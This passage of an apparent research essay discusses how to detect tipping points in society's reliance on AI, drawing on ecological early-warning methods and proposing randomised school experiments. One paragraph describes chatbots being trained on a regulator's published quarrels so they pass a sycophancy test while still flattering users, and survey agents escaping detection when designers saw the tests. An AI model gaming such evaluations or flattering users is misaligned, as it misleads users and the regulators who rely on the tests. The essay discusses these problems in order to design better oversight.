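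Public text can also be misleading. If AI writes a growing share of forum posts and articles, the ideas in them may become less varied even though people's own ideas have not. "Using AI" has also changed in meaning, since a few years ago it usually meant opening a chatbot, but now a search engine may show an AI answer that nobody asked for. Surveys could avoid part of the problem of shifting meaning by asking how people did a particular task, such as settling a quarrel or writing a letter, and whom or what they consulted.

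Supervised in-person tests are the most reliable signal left. They are expensive, so researchers could give them to a small random sample and use the results to check a larger online survey. But these tests cannot get around the fact that each society has only one short history of AI use, and that most societies use chatbots from the same few companies.

### Reactions to a warning

People may act on a warning and prevent the shift it predicted, which would make the warning look like a false alarm. If schools with slow recovery brought back handwritten exams and their pupils never became dependent, nobody could tell from those schools alone whether the danger had been real. A monitoring programme that flags 40 schools but can help only 20 in the first year could choose those 20 at random. The other 20 would show what happens without help, and the programme could offer them the same help a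 year later.

People may also respond before anyone issues a warning, which can hide the loss of resilience. If a teacher gives extra lessons whenever scores dip, the scores recover quickly even though pupils find it harder to relearn the skill by themselves. *Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere* notes that adding human behaviour to ecosystem models can mute the usual warning signals, but that signals from the human side often predict shifts better than those from the environment. The school would therefore need to record the number of extra lessons as well as the scores. If pupils need more lessons every year to keep their scores steady, the school is losing resilience.

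*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports a negative result for the collapse of honey bee colonies. Bees regulate the temperature of their hive, so one possible explanation is that it stays normal until too few of them are left to do the work.

Companies could respond to an indicator by improving their scores without making their chatbots less sycophantic. If a regulator published a list of quarrels and penalised chatbots that sided with the user, companies could train their models on those quarrels. The models would then pass the test but might still flatter users in other conversations. Zhang and colleagues' tests detected every survey agent whose designers had not seen the tests, but none whose designer had full access to them. A regulator should therefore keep some questions secret, replace them regularly and compare the results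 with a sample of real conversations.

### What comparison and deliberate disturbance can rescue

Researchers can best answer these objections by comparing many groups and disturbing some of them on purpose, rather than waiting for a single society's record to show a trend. For example, Carpenter and colleagues added bass to one lake and used another for comparison.

An experiment can hold the AI's strength constant, which nobody can do for a whole society. Researchers could give comparable schools or offices fixed versions of an AI system, from weak to strong, then interrupt AI use in some groups and measure how quickly unaided skill recovered. In the simplest model by Frigerio and colleagues, the slowest recovery takes almost four times as long when *b*ₐ is 0.92 as when it is 0.6. Comparing groups at these two levels could reveal the difference within a year or two, without waiting for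 a single population's AI to improve.

This design addresses several of the problems above. Because the researchers cause the disturbances, changes in outside shocks matter less. They can test skills in person, which keeps AI out of the answers. With enough groups, they can also see how often chance tips one of them, and whether groups with different histories end up in the same state under the same conditions. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* calls for a balanced sample of systems that shifted and systems that did not, which this kind of experiment would provide.

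Comparing countries or professions is less reliable than running an experiment. If lawyers recover their unaided skills more slowly than programmers, they may be closer to a tipping point, but legal skills may also take longer to relearn. It would be better to compare how much each profession's recovery speed has changed since its earlier tests. Comparing countries could be informative when they introduce restrictions at different times, provided that people can't easily get around them.

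The results could also go out of date quickly. In Lambiotte's simulations, when AI improves over two years, the value of AI-assisted work rises by 0.12 during a 12-week interruption, more than a third of the distance between the folds. When the same improvement takes seven years, the value rises by less than 0.04. At the faster pace, researchers would have to test AI systems before most people had access to them, or their results would apply to a product no longer in use.

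These methods can therefore still be used to measure how resilient groups are now and to test whether the loop between disuse and reliance has two stable states. They cannot predict when a whole society will tip, because that also depends on future products, shared shocks and people's reactions. They also miss larger-scale feedbacks, because a hundred schools are too few to change how a company trains its models or to empty a public forum that millions of people use.

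To study how flattery and reliance reinforce each other, outsiders would need companies to publish their own test results and say which version of the AI they released.
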